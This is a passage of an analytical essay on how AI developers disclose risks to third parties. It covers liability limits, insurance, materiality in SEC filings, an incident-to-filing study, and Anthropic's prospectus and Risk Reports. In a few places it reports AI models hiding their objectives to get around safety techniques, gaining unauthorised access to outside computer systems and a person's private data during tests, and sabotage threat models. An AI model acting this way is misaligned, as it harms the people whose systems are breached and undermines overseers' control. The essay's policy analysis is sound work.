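The gap also weakens the developer's financial incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of the catastrophe. It reduces the expected loss by $500 million, but the developer's own expected payment falls by only $25 million, so a developer that considered nothing else would not buy it. A safeguard that instead halved the size of the catastrophe, to $500 billion, would reduce the expected loss by the same amount but leave the developer's expected payment unchanged, because either loss would take everything it has. Noema's *Your AI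 Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a disaster that kills a million people: once the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Steven Shavell wrote the standard analysis of it.

The formula probably overstates what victims would receive, because it assumes that courts would hold the developer responsible for the whole loss and that all of its assets would go to the victims. Much of a developer's value lies in its software and staff, which may be worth far less in a bankruptcy. The formula also understates the developer's reasons for care, because it leaves out future profits, reputation and employees' consciences. Finally, it considers only one size of loss. The same developer could pay for a $1 billion loss in full, so the overall share that falls on others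 depends on how much of the risk comes from the largest disasters. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of it does.

Shareholders in insurers have limited liability too, but an insurer must hold enough capital to meet its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). Frontier AI developers face no comparable requirement to hold capital against the harm their models might do.

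### Proposals to make developers pay earlier

If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, one answer is to award them earlier. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes doing this in near-miss cases. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. The developers and deployers would then pay each participant $20 million in punitive damages for that risk, on top of compensation for the harm.

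The extra payment is 200 times the actual harm, and American courts are wary of such multiples. They also usually require malice or recklessness before awarding extra damages, a rule Weil would change. A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen, although, as he says, any policy for reducing AI risk relies on a similar estimate. The more serious weakness, which he concedes, is that the method works only if a near miss comes before the catastrophe, because courts need an earlier failure to punish.

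Compulsory insurance would spread the cost over time through premiums, and insurers that assess risk carefully would charge careless developers more. But insurers are small relative to the potential losses. Trout estimates that one company can insure at most about $20 billion commercially. In the example above, that would let victims recover 7% of the loss instead of 5%. A $1 trillion loss would also use up nearly all the surplus capital of American property and casualty insurers, which he reports as about $1.1 trillion in total. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

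Nuclear power offers a precedent for going further. Under the American Price-Anderson Act, as Trout and colleagues describe it, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. They suggest a similar structure for AI, perhaps with a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Weil opposes this model for AI because, he argues, regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He therefore thinks developers should continue to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each training run, based on estimates of the danger from outside experts and the developers themselves. He acknowledges that even a government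 could not compensate anyone for human extinction, so at that extreme the fee would work as a tax on danger.

Trout has become more sceptical that developers' inability to pay damages, known as the judgment-proof problem, has much influence on how they behave. His *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) drew on the nuclear precedent to argue for compulsory insurance. A year later he concluded, to his own surprise, that insurers could do more good in other ways than by solving this problem. By his mid-2025 figures, the largest technology companies could absorb a $20 billion bill but many start-ups might not, though some of those start-ups have grown enormously since. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders matter more. Trout,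 who works for a company in the AI insurance business, still favours compulsory insurance on these other grounds.

His doubts about what makes developers careful seem reasonable, but they don't change the 95% that nobody would repay. A policyholder's main concern is whether the insurer can pay, so the solvency ratio is very useful to her. A hospital patient would learn little of use from a developer's balance sheet because she needs the catastrophe not to happen. She needs facts about prevention: what the model can do, which safeguards are in place, and who has checked them.

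### Being affected as a claim to information

A policyholder is entitled to information because the insurer owes her money, and an investor because his money is at risk. The patient's claim needs a different basis, which the American philosopher John Dewey offered in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey considered a transaction private if it affects only the people who take part in it. When it affects others seriously enough that someone needs to manage those effects systematically, those others form a public, even if they have never met and don't know that they have anything in common.

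Dewey thought the trouble with modern societies was that industry had created effects so wide and indirect that the people who suffered them could not recognise themselves as a group. His remedy began with disclosure, because a public cannot exist without "full publicity in respect to all consequences which concern it". On this view, people who have never used a chatbot cannot join with others to demand better safeguards until they know that the danger exists and that others share it.

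Democratic theorists have a related idea, the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out a circularity: who is affected depends on what the group decides, and what it decides depends on who is in it. He argued that avoiding this requires including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Goodin treated this as a reason to think about global institutions or compensating outsiders, but many readers take it as a sign that the principle is flawed.

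The same objection applies to risk reports. If a pathogen could reach any country, everyone alive has a claim to be the audience, and defining the audience this way doesn't help a writer decide what to put on the first page.

However, a claim to information is easier to extend than a claim to a vote, because an additional reader takes nothing from those who already have the report, whereas an additional voter dilutes everyone else's vote. Some details would help attackers, but that is a reason to withhold them from everyone. Dewey's condition that the consequences be serious also allows for stronger and weaker claims. For example, hospital managers in a city with old computer systems have a stronger claim to details about cyberattacks than people who would only face slightly higher prices.

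Another objection is that being affected often creates no claim. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice will change all their lives, but none of them has a right to a say in it. Similarly, a restaurant that loses customers to a better one next door has no right to see its recipes. The objection shows that the claim needs a narrower basis than being affected. Unlike the suitors, who lose something they hoped for but had no right to, the patient could lose her health or her life, which other people already have a duty not to endanger.

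On that narrower basis, bystanders have a strong claim to know about physical dangers. Workers have a weaker claim, since societies generally let companies compete even when people lose their jobs as a result. Workers may still deserve warning, but that would have to be argued on other grounds, such as their rights as citizens to debate economic policy. Lawmakers have acted on claims like the bystanders' before, for people who live near hazardous factories.

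### How far the difference is one of degree

The contrast between policyholders and third parties is less sharp than in the table. More than a billion people use AI, so in many countries much of the affected public are customers. If enough of them left together, a developer would have to listen. But each would give up a useful product and barely reduce a danger she shares with everyone else. Small policyholders have a similar reason to leave the checking of insurers to others, though one who switches insurers escapes the risk.

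A retiree with a guaranteed lifetime income from an insurer is about as unable to escape the risk of harm as a bystander to frontier AI. But he is better placed because he knows which company could harm him, it owes him a definite sum, and a supervisor monitors it on his behalf.

Trouble at insurers can also harm people who hold no policy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their cover. Bank loans often required that cover, and its sudden absence grounded commercial aircraft and halted major construction projects, according to Trout and colleagues. People who lost work as a result were third parties to the insurance contracts, and no solvency report would have helped them.

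Most of the differences are of degree, since insurance also affects bystanders and AI also has customers. But if an insurer fails, most of the loss falls on people who have a claim on the insurer, while in the trillion-dollar example nearly all of it could fall on people who have no such claim. The rules that protect accident victims also grew out of decades of car accidents, each small enough for the victim to be paid and for legislators to learn from it.

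The public's position differs from an insurance policyholder's in kind, rather than degree, only in the very largest AI disasters. No fund or government could compensate people for a loss on that scale, and there might be no later chance to improve the rules. For everyday harms such as bad advice or faulty code, a developer's report can help customers choose a provider, much as an insurer's report does. A report on catastrophic risk has to be useful to people who can't opt out of the risk or be compensated afterwards.

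## What reports to investors leave out about harm to other people

Some frontier AI developers already have to publish a report on what could go wrong, because they sell shares to the American public. They write it for investors, so a company may leave out a harm to other people if that harm is unlikely to cost the company much.

### Financial and impact materiality

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets for shares and bonds, must describe their main risks under the heading "Risk Factors". They do this in the prospectus they publish before selling shares to the public, and then in every annual report. They have to include a risk only if it is material. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It added in 1988 that the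 materiality of an event that may or may not happen depends on how likely the event is and how large it would be relative to the company as a whole.

Lawyers and accountants call this rule financial materiality. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice about tax refunds, and 20 million people lose $100 each. The harm is $2 billion. Few people will sue over $100, so the company expects to pay back only 5% of it:

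cost to the company = share that returns × harm = 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million

If the company is worth $1 trillion, that is 0.01% of its value, and a reasonable investor could ignore it. (The figures are invented.)

Under impact materiality, a company must disclose a risk if it matters to the people it would harm, even if it never costs the company anything. The relevant figure is then the full $2 billion. Under double materiality, which the EU's sustainability reporting rules use, a company must disclose a risk if either rule requires it.

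Defenders of financial materiality argue that investors' reports will cover serious harms anyway, because harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. This has happened with Grok, the chatbot from SpaceX's AI business xAI, which has drawn lawsuits and investigations over explicit images of people who never consented to them. SpaceX has reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026).

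If an AI model helps criminals attack hospitals and banks, a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies may lose money on those businesses even if the developer pays nothing. But the legal test is what matters to someone deciding whether to buy the developer's own shares, so the fund's losses on other companies do not clearly count.

The company's share of the cost of harm to other people depends on whether somebody can make it pay. That share will be small when each victim loses little, when nobody can trace the harm to one company, or when the damage is to something no single person owns, such as reliable news. Limited liability reduces the share further in the largest disasters.

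### Matching incidents to filings

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether AI harms appear in companies' reports to investors. They collected 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. The incidents came from three public databases that rely heavily on news coverage. They then gathered 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that provided or used a system involved in at least one incident.

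A company can't describe a particular incident before it happens, but it can warn of that kind of harm. The researchers therefore used language models to sort both the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 risk types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and harm to the information ecosystem. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's.

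Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how the matching works. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had warned of that type of risk in its filings before and after the incident, so it counted as disclosed. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet did not warn of that type of risk in either filing.

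Of the 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company with suitable filings from both before and after the incident. The rest dropped out of the comparison, usually because no SEC-registered company was involved.

| | Company had disclosed the risk type before the incident | Company had not |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed it afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Company did not disclose it afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

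In half of the cases, the company never told investors about the type of risk involved. Companies disclosed the risk type in 67% of system failures (incidents in which a system malfunctioned, made errors or came under attack), but in 2% of social system harms, which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

Companies were also less likely to disclose risks that harmed society as a whole. They never disclosed the risk type in 78% of those incidents, compared with 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because an identifiable victim can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere. Fraud fits that explanation. Companies left out 42% of fraud incidents, although investors might be expected to care about fraud. In most of them, a user or outsider had misused the system, for example to run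 deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

The overall share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

### What investors learn from the warnings

A filing can match an incident and still contain little information. In 89 of 94 sampled incidents that companies had covered both before and after they happened, the passage described the right kind of harm. But nearly half of the matching passages were general remarks about the company's AI. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering an episode in which its Bing chatbot made things up during long conversations.

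Companies seldom changed their warnings after an incident. Only about 1% of the incidents led a company to revise a warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents to investors. When companies began to disclose new types of risk, only 6% of these additions followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Almost all of the additions came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Investors therefore seem to learn more about companies' general worries than about what a particular company's systems have done.

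Some warnings also leave out the people who would be hurt. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type a company disclosed at some point, the passages described harm only to the company, through fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation.

### How firm the result is

The contrast between 67% and 2% depends partly on how narrowly the researchers defined a match. They repeated the comparison with seven broad groups of risks instead of 24 types, and then counted any disclosure of any AI harm as a match.

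| What counted as a match | All incidents never disclosed | System failures never disclosed | Social system harms never disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24 types) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same broad group (7 groups) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Companies omit social system harms more often at every level of matching, but the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then to 13 as the match gets broader. We can therefore be more confident that the gap exists than about how large it is. Allmendinger and colleagues still have a good reason to prefer the narrow match, because with seven groups, a warning that a chatbot may give inaccurate answers would count as disclosing the harm to Turkish newspapers.

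Two other checks support this finding. The researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and compared them with the filings again. By chance, companies would have disclosed 29% of social system harms in advance, but they disclosed only 1%. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and for none of its social system harms.

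The study provides less evidence about frontier AI than its size might suggest. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. Some of these companies build frontier models, but many of the incidents concern other things, such as Tesla's driver assistance or injuries to Amazon's workers. Most of the 328 companies are not frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public filings in the period, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The researchers also looked only at securities filings, so a developer that described a risk at length in a system card could still have counted as silent.

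The 2% figure also does not cover the dangers that matter most to the hospital patient. Cyberattacks and weapons are a separate risk type, one of those that companies disclose most often. One company had disclosed it by the end of 2022, and 45% had by the third quarter of 2026. But malicious use accounts for 43% of all incidents and only 8% of the matched ones, largely because the records often don't include the company that provided or deployed the system. The study therefore has the least evidence about strangers harmed by criminals using AI.

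Allmendinger and colleagues could not see what the incidents cost companies, so they could not show directly that financial materiality caused the omissions. Another study suggests that materiality may not be the only cause. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Besides annual reports, these included documents about AI risks and governance, where companies don't have to apply a test of what matters to investors. Almost no company acknowledged that AI could concentrate power. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. If companies omit these risks even where no materiality test applies, relaxing the test will not be enough to get them to disclose the risks.

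### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) on 26 October 2026. It had about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

One reason for such length is legal. Companies are unlikely to face a private fraud suit for staying completely silent about a risk in their regular reports, although the SEC can still act against them. But if a prospectus omits a material fact that the company should have included, people who buy the shares can sue. Lawyers therefore have good reason to put in anything that might matter.

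Anthropic's warnings to investors go well beyond the usual ones about competition and regulation. It says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It acknowledges that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills writes, a model obtained a person's private information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. These disclosures are more specific than most of the warnings Allmendinger and colleagues collected, because Anthropic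 describes events that had already happened.

Even so, the risks appear mainly as things that could happen to Anthropic. For example, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This means that shareholders could lose their entire investment in a catastrophe, but also that the people it injures might never be compensated.

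Anthropic uses similar wording to explain what could go wrong as its models write more of its code and do more of its safety research. It warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work, introduce vulnerabilities into its systems, or lead to models operating outside its controls. These are all problems for the business. They might also eventually lead to a model harming people outside the company, but readers have to infer this themselves.

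Anthropic departs from this pattern when it warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" in ways that harm society. In the incident study, companies almost never disclosed social system harms such as this one. Financial materiality therefore allows a company to discuss harm to others and to decide how much to say about it.

Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic did say. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in IPO history. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI companies' publications, complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger quite a lot to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the warnings are extreme by the standards of other prospectuses but mild for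 a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

### Why extinction hardly matters to an investor's decision

There is a more basic reason why a prospectus is a poor place to learn about the very worst outcomes. Suppose an investor can choose between a developer's shares, which he expects to be worth $120 next year, and a government bond, which he expects to be worth $110. Both estimates assume that humanity survives. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, then:

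expected value of the shares = 0.9 × $120 = $108

expected value of the bond = 0.9 × $110 = $99

The shares are still the better choice, and would be at any chance of extinction below 100%, because extinction makes every investment worthless. He might care very much about the risk as a human being, and he might refuse to fund the company on principle, although one small investor's refusal would barely affect what the company does. But the risk of extinction is close to immaterial to which asset is the better investment. A smaller disaster that bankrupted the developer but left the government solvent would matter more to his decision.

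Investors weren't deterred in this case. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November set no price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced a range of $70 to $78 a share with a second amendment on 10 November. The sale then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Buyers may have known about the risks for years, thought them exaggerated, or judged the shares cheap anyway. None of those reactions gives the company a reason to become safer, and the fourth step of the action cycle requires one.

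Shareholders who want more caution have limited power to demand it, though they can sell their shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company run by the founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders, and a separate trust elects a majority of the directors.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, described harm to other people as harm to the business even more plainly. In its prospectus, quoted by PC Gamer, the company warned that Grok's "Spicy" modes, which can produce explicit material, may increase the risk of "regulatory scrutiny, enforcement actions, litigation, or claims of harm", along with reputational damage and a backlash from users or advertisers. Reuters journalists Satter, Wang and Dastin report a related warning that the company could lose access to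 some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images.

The people in the images appear in the warning mainly as possible claimants. Shareholders can use it to estimate how much the company might lose. A woman who fears that someone will make such an image of her would want to know how many people have complained, how quickly the company removes images, and whether it has changed the tool to refuse such requests. Some of that information would interest investors too, but the company can meet its obligation to them by describing the legal and commercial risks.

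No similar comparison is possible yet for OpenAI. It submitted its draft prospectus to the SEC confidentially in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). SEC rules require it to make the prospectus public at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which gives its directors a legal duty that directors of most companies lack. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's main business is also a Delaware public benefit corporation.

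Such a company must report periodically on how it has served its public purpose and the people it affects. On its face, this is impact materiality in American law. The report must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

But Section 366 of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires the company to provide this statement only to its shareholders, at least once every two years. The company can commit itself in its charter or bylaws to publishing the statement, or to using a standard or certification from an outside body, but the law doesn't require either. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough where that is less than 2%. Under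 the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them.

The statement may cover the hospital patient, but she has no right to receive it and cannot challenge it. An insurer's policyholder is much better off, because the insurer has to publish its solvency report.

Anthropic has a public benefit report on its website. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticises the company's disclosures in this area for describing effort rather than results. If the criticism is right, publishing the report is not enough, because outsiders need results to judge whether the effort worked.

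### The proposal for a Public Risk Statement

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at the Fletcher School at Tufts University, points out that the modern prospectus developed after the railway manias to tell investors what could go wrong for them. He thinks AI needs a second document, a Public Risk Statement, to set out the harm a developer's products could do to everyone else.

He starts with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with Oxfam. It draws on investigations, court cases, media coverage and technical reports, and identifies who was harmed and whether remedies are ready. He compared the register with Anthropic's prospectus and found that the company mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, in which people lose abilities as they come to depend on a machine. A Public Risk Statement would have to explain who checks the AI's work and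 whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. It would also examine whether customers' productivity gains depend on poor oversight.

These are good questions, and a worker or patient could understand the answers, but the proposal is weaker on who should answer them. Chakravorti's examples of harms missing from the prospectus include a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan moderator who labelled disturbing content. The Dutch case dates from before Anthropic had released a product, and the moderator's work was for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic can report on its own models and customers but has no special knowledge of what other companies' systems did. A register of harms across the whole industry is useful, but an outside body is better placed than Anthropic to keep it.

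Developers could also object that they already publish system cards and, in Anthropic's case, Risk Reports, without waiting for a risk to threaten profits. They could add that another document might create more work but attract few readers. This objection has some merit for catastrophic risks, but less for harm to workers or to public information, which reports on catastrophic risk are not designed to cover.

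Lawyers might also fill the statement with vague warnings. Anthropic already tells investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", so it has a reason to word them defensively. Cybersecurity is a discouraging precedent. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' warnings about cyber risk once had some connection with later breaches. The connection weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed.

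Chakravorti argues that the costs to third parties will eventually matter to future investors as well. This argument may help persuade a company to write the statement, but it is risky to rely on. The patient has a claim to know about physical danger whether or not it affects the share price, and if a company includes harms because shareholders may one day pay for them, the harms that never cost it money will again be the easiest to leave out.

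Allmendinger and colleagues discuss a different remedy: public authorities could make more harms expensive for companies. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines for prohibited practices of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A harm that could cost that much would matter to investors, so companies would have to disclose it. This could work for many everyday harms, but it would do little about a catastrophe too large for the developer to pay for.

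Legislators can also require companies to put specific facts about harm to others into the reports that investors already read. Evidence from other industries is encouraging. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries fell after American mining companies had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so the drop in injuries seems to have come from putting them in front of investors. Saeri and colleagues cite a study finding that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors once they had to report them annually.

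A company can easily count injuries and tons of carbon dioxide and publish the figures every year. An AI developer could do the same with security breaches, serious complaints or cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to someone's computers. The chance of a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder to estimate, and outsiders would need to see the reasoning behind the number.

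## Which readers current AI risk reports are written for

Anthropic publishes much of the reasoning behind its risk estimates. Anyone can download its Risk Reports, but following the argument takes some training in AI safety. New laws on frontier AI add government officials as readers and let developers tell them some things that the public may never see.

### What Anthropic has to report

Anthropic sets the rules for its Risk Reports in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework introduced in 2023 for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version listed on Anthropic's website in early December.

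The company must publish a report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every model that the public can use. It also covers models used only inside the company if they pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described. Each report must contain:

- Threats: which catastrophes Anthropic assesses and how it chose them.
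- Evidence: test results and other information about what each model can do and how it tends to behave.
- Safeguards: what is in place and how well it works.
- Remaining risk: how much danger is left after the safeguards, for each threat and overall.
- Justification: whether the benefits justify the risks, and why.
- Record since the last report: safeguards that changed or lapsed, decisions to start using new models internally, and goals the company missed.

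Most of these items have counterparts in an insurer's Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR), but an insurer doesn't have to argue that its business is worth the danger it poses to other people.

If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses much greater risks than any it has analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days, without waiting for the next Risk Report. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) analyses a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, and came out in April, between the two Risk Reports.

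### A test built around an expert reader

Anthropic may remove material from the public version to comply with the law, keep trade secrets, protect public safety or respect people's privacy. It must disclose each redaction and tries to give a brief reason.

The policy also calls a report "significantly redacted" if it omits information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in judging the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully decide whether to agree. The wording resembles the reasonable-investor test in American securities law, and under both tests, what counts as a serious omission depends on the chosen reader.

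Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's computers during a test, and the developer removes the hospital's name from its public report. A safety researcher could still work out how the model got in and whether it might happen again, so the redaction would probably not count as significant. But the hospital's patients would want the name more than anything else in the report.

The test also has limited effect, because Anthropic has to get an outside review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A significantly redacted report on models below that threshold needs no outside review unless Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of its directors, asks for one. The trust had not asked for one when the August report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor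 chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the threshold. The independent evaluator METR reviewed that part of the report anyway and thought it plausible that they had (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

Anthropic produces each report in several versions. At least 200 employees receive the full text, other staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted one, and everyone else gets the public version. A hospital patient and a competitor's safety researcher therefore get the same text, because the versions differ in how much confidential information they contain. The two parts of the new SFCR, by contrast, are written for readers with different levels of knowledge.

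The company expects to influence the public indirectly, through outside reviewers whose judgments it wants to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public". It describes this kind of review as an experiment.

### The reports of February and August 2026

Anthropic's February report is at least 102 pages long and has a section for each of four dangers. One of these is sabotage, which here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

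| Danger | Length of section | Anthropic's rating in February |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | 45 pages | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | 5 pages | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | 17 pages | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | 7 pages | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

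The danger with the highest rating gets only seven pages. A researcher would understand that sabotage needs more space because it involves many separate pathways, each requiring a long argument. But a reader who judges importance by length would be misled.

A three-page summary table near the front is the easiest part to read, but even it uses the terms "classifier guards" (filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers) and "universal jailbreaks" (ways of getting past a model's safeguards on many questions).

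The August report is much longer, at 186 pages. Anthropic published it on 14 August, with information up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment reads like a proof, with eight numbered claims and many sub-claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out the reasoning. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind,

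risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The total risk is the sum of the three results. Anthropic uses qualitative terms such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to argue for the factors.

This structure is useful to an expert, who can accept the formula and dispute a single factor. Mowshowitz, for example, disputes Anthropic's view that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe caused by unknown misalignment that affects a model in many situations. He argues that Anthropic would by definition not have detected such misalignment, so it probably would not have protected itself against it.

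The final ratings are harder to use. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. Many people would call a yearly chance of either one in a million or one in 10,000 "very low". For a hypothetical catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, the first means an expected 10 deaths a year and the second means 1,000. Insurers' capital requirements are at least based on a fixed standard, the one-in-200-year loss.

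In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". It also retroactively raised February's rating for known kinds of weapons to "low", after discovering that its filters had not covered some contractors. No outside expert could have found that gap by reading the February report, because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

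Even practised readers find the August report hard to read. Mowshowitz, who regularly reads such documents, calls it "a rough one to fully get through". A security blogger at ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), recommends the full report to anyone with "a high tolerance for formal risk-decomposition prose". The trade press article *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk report* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) seems to have misread the report's structure. It describes a "Threat Model 1" for catastrophes such as biological weapons and a "Threat Model 2" for smaller hazards. In the report, "autonomy threat model 1" is misalignment and "autonomy threat model 2" is automated research, and Anthropic treats both as potentially catastrophic.

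### Harms outside the reports

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as those that threaten humanity's existence or destabilise global systems. The Risk Reports therefore don't set out to assess lost jobs, bad medical advice or explicit images made without consent. The company deals with other risks through its usage rules and its research on society.

More surprisingly, the Risk Report doesn't list cyberattacks among its main threats either. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but finds the omission odd. So a patient worried about criminals shutting down her hospital's computers can't find that danger among the main threats, although someone worried about an engineered pathogen can find theirs in the report.

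She would have to know about a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025. It describes how Anthropic assesses and reduces several risks, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Results for particular models appear in their system cards. An expert can piece together Anthropic's full account of the risks from these documents, but a newcomer may not realise that the Risk Report is only part of it.

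### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind organize their public risk reporting mainly by model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. The company publishes a system card with each major new model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar risks, as well as harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control. The company published a separate report on these risks with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, alongside the usual model card, a shorter description of a model and its limits.

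Both companies' frameworks include cyberattacks, so their documents come closer to addressing the hospital patient's concern. The ratings can also affect what a company does. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

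But these documents are no easier for her to read. They report scores on specialised tests, which suits researchers and businesses deciding whether to build on the model. A system card accompanies a release, so it mostly covers whether one model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the whole company, so the August report could discuss Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses heavily itself but has no plans to release.

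### California's SB 53

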